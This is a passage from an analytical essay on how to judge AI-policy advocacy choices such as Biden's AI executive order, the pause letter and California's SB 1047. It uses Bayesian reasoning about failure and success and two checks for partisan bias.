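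Trump later revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and Congress passed no law that substantively regulated AI before 2026, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*. Waiting for Congress would therefore probably have produced no such law by then, unless the order itself prevented one.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said in *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order* that the order "quickly politicized this issue" and derailed growing momentum in Congress. But soon after the signing, Schumer, Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young met Biden to discuss AI legislation, and Schumer called the meeting constructive, according to Akin Gump's *"Big Four" Senators Respond to AI Executive Order*. That December, Schumer still described a comprehensive bipartisan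 law as "exceedingly ambitious", Fortune (2023) reported. Talks continued, though Thierer could be right that they had become harder.

### How far a failure should change a verdict

A failure should usually lower a reviewer's opinion of a choice, but often only slightly. If 50 of 100 sound political choices fail, and 70 of 100 unsound ones do, then 50 of the 120 failures came from sound choices. A reviewer who first thought a choice equally likely to be sound or unsound should therefore, after it fails, put the chance that it was sound at about 42%.

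This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence. The result depends on how much more often unsound choices fail than sound ones. If unsound choices failed 55% of the time instead of 70%, the same failure would lower the chance that the choice was sound only to 48%. If unsound choices failed 95% of the time and sound ones 20%, that chance would fall to 17%.

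The revocation of Biden's AI executive order is closer to the 48% case. Trump revoked the order together with dozens of Biden's other actions, so better drafting would probably not have saved it. More Republican allies might have helped a little.

Success calls for the same restraint, because with the original figures it raises the chance that a choice was sound only from 50% to 63%. If the Democrats had won, defenders who then declared the order a triumph would have been reading too much into one election.

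A reviewer should also avoid counting one event twice. Two independent failures by the same team would lower the figure to about 34%. But if Trump's victory led to both the end of the order and the loss of friendly officials, they should count as one failure.

### The other three efforts

In March 2023 the organisers of the pause letter could have asked only for audits, regulators and liability, or published a warning with no demands. They had little reason to expect a full halt. In the workshop that spring, forecasters gave a 50% chance that three of the largest laboratories would jointly promise, by 2027, to limit development or release of their models. That commitment would be far weaker than an immediate stop, and the laboratories had almost four years to make it. The forecasters also gave Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis each around a 25% chance of publicly opposing racing by 2025.

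Government limits on large AI training runs also looked unlikely. In Manifold's prediction market *Will the US government commit to legal restrictions on large AI training*, which cites the letter, one trader put the chance of such restrictions before 2025 at 15–20%, and the United States imposed none in that time.

A demand that will probably fail can still be worth making if it draws attention to other demands that might succeed. The organisers were right to make a halt their main request only if it won the letter's other proposals more support than they would have had alone.

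The extinction-risk statement could have included a policy, but its organisers might have lost signatures. Whether they were right to leave one out depends on whether the company heads and leading scientists would have signed a more specific text. The company heads had not signed the pause letter, which gave the organisers some reason to doubt it. If private drafts showed that the same people had accepted a call for independent testing, the decision to leave out a policy would look much worse.

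Scott Wiener and his allies made at least two choices about SB 1047. They introduced a broad bill in February 2024, and in August they pressed ahead with a milder version instead of a much narrower one. Whether these were good choices depends on how likely Newsom seemed at the time to sign each kind of bill. If a narrow law was worth half as much as the broad one, the broad bill was the better bet only if Newsom seemed more than half as likely to sign it as the narrow one.

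The campaigners could not have known that Governor Newsom would sign the narrower SB 53 a year later, so messages from his office in the summer of 2024 would be better evidence for judging their decisions. If his staff had told Wiener which parts of SB 1047 would lead to a veto, keeping those parts was a mistake. If his staff had refused to say, keeping them was a gamble that a reasonable campaigner might have taken.

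### Two checks for party bias

Even careful reviewers may estimate the odds and value the outcomes in ways that suit the party they favour. One way to check for this is to swap the parties. They could imagine that a Republican president had signed the order with help from advocates whose main donor gave heavily to Republicans, and that a Democrat had then revoked it. A critic who calls the real advocates careless should say the same of the imagined ones, and a defender who blames Trump for the loss of the order should be equally willing to blame the Democrat.

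Trump's June 2026 order makes the exercise less hypothetical, because it sets up a government benchmark for dangerous abilities, which a future compulsory system could use. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* considers the order a sturdier basis for reviewing models than Biden's. Advocates who help Trump's officials build the benchmark run a similar risk of having their work reversed. Anyone who thinks advocates should never rely on one president's order would have to advise against this work too.

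Biden kept Trump's AI orders, so an advocate in 2023 might reasonably have thought an executive order was more likely to survive under a Democratic successor than under a Republican one. A reviewer can treat the two cases differently for a reason like that, but should be able to state the reason and cite evidence from the time.

The other check is to imagine that Kamala Harris had won the 2024 election. The reporting duty would probably have survived, and any criticism that rests on the order's revocation would not apply. Thierer's criticism would still apply, because he made it before the vote and it concerned Congress. So would the complaint that the order required too little of companies.

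The defenders' case would still have had weaknesses if Harris had won. At the time of the British AI safety summit in November 2023, she turned the discussion towards present harms such as faulty healthcare algorithms and deepfakes (Fortune, 2024). She might have kept the whole order but put more effort into those problems than into catastrophic risks. A defender who assumes that a Democratic victory would have delivered everything the advocates wanted also relies too much on the election.

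### Objections to the procedure

Nobody can measure whether a backlash does 4 points of damage or 8, so the values are guesses. But a critic who says the order was not worth the damage has made the same guess without writing it down. Writing the guesses down at least makes it clear where two people disagree. If both expect a Republican backlash but one thinks Congress had a 5% chance of passing a law and the other thinks 30%, they should look at what senators were saying in 2023 rather than argue about whether the advocates were partisan. If small changes in the guesses reverse the answer, the choice was close.

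Experienced advocates should also have foreseen a possible change of president, and the calculation treats the order's revocation and survival as equally likely. Foreseeing a risk doesn't make it wrong to take, but it creates a duty to prepare. Trump's promise in December 2023 to revoke the order gave advocates more than a year's warning, in which they could press the Commerce Department to finish its formal rule or put more work into the bill to establish the AI Safety Institute in law. A reviewer should judge those preparations by the odds as they stood in 2024, and separately from the decision to help with the order, which could have been sound even if the preparations were not.

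The most serious worry is that, even in a careful analysis, a defender can always find odds that make a failed choice look wise, and a critic can find odds that make it look foolish. It helps if each writes down their probabilities, with a dated source for every one, before seeing the other's. They should also apply the procedure to successes such as SB 53, where luck may have hidden bad reasoning.

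Finally, a defender should be able to say what evidence would change the verdict. For the order, one example would be a memo from the summer of 2023 showing that advocates had turned down a Republican senator's offer to sponsor a mandatory reporting bill in order to work with the White House. Such a memo would count heavily against the advocates whichever party had won in 2024.
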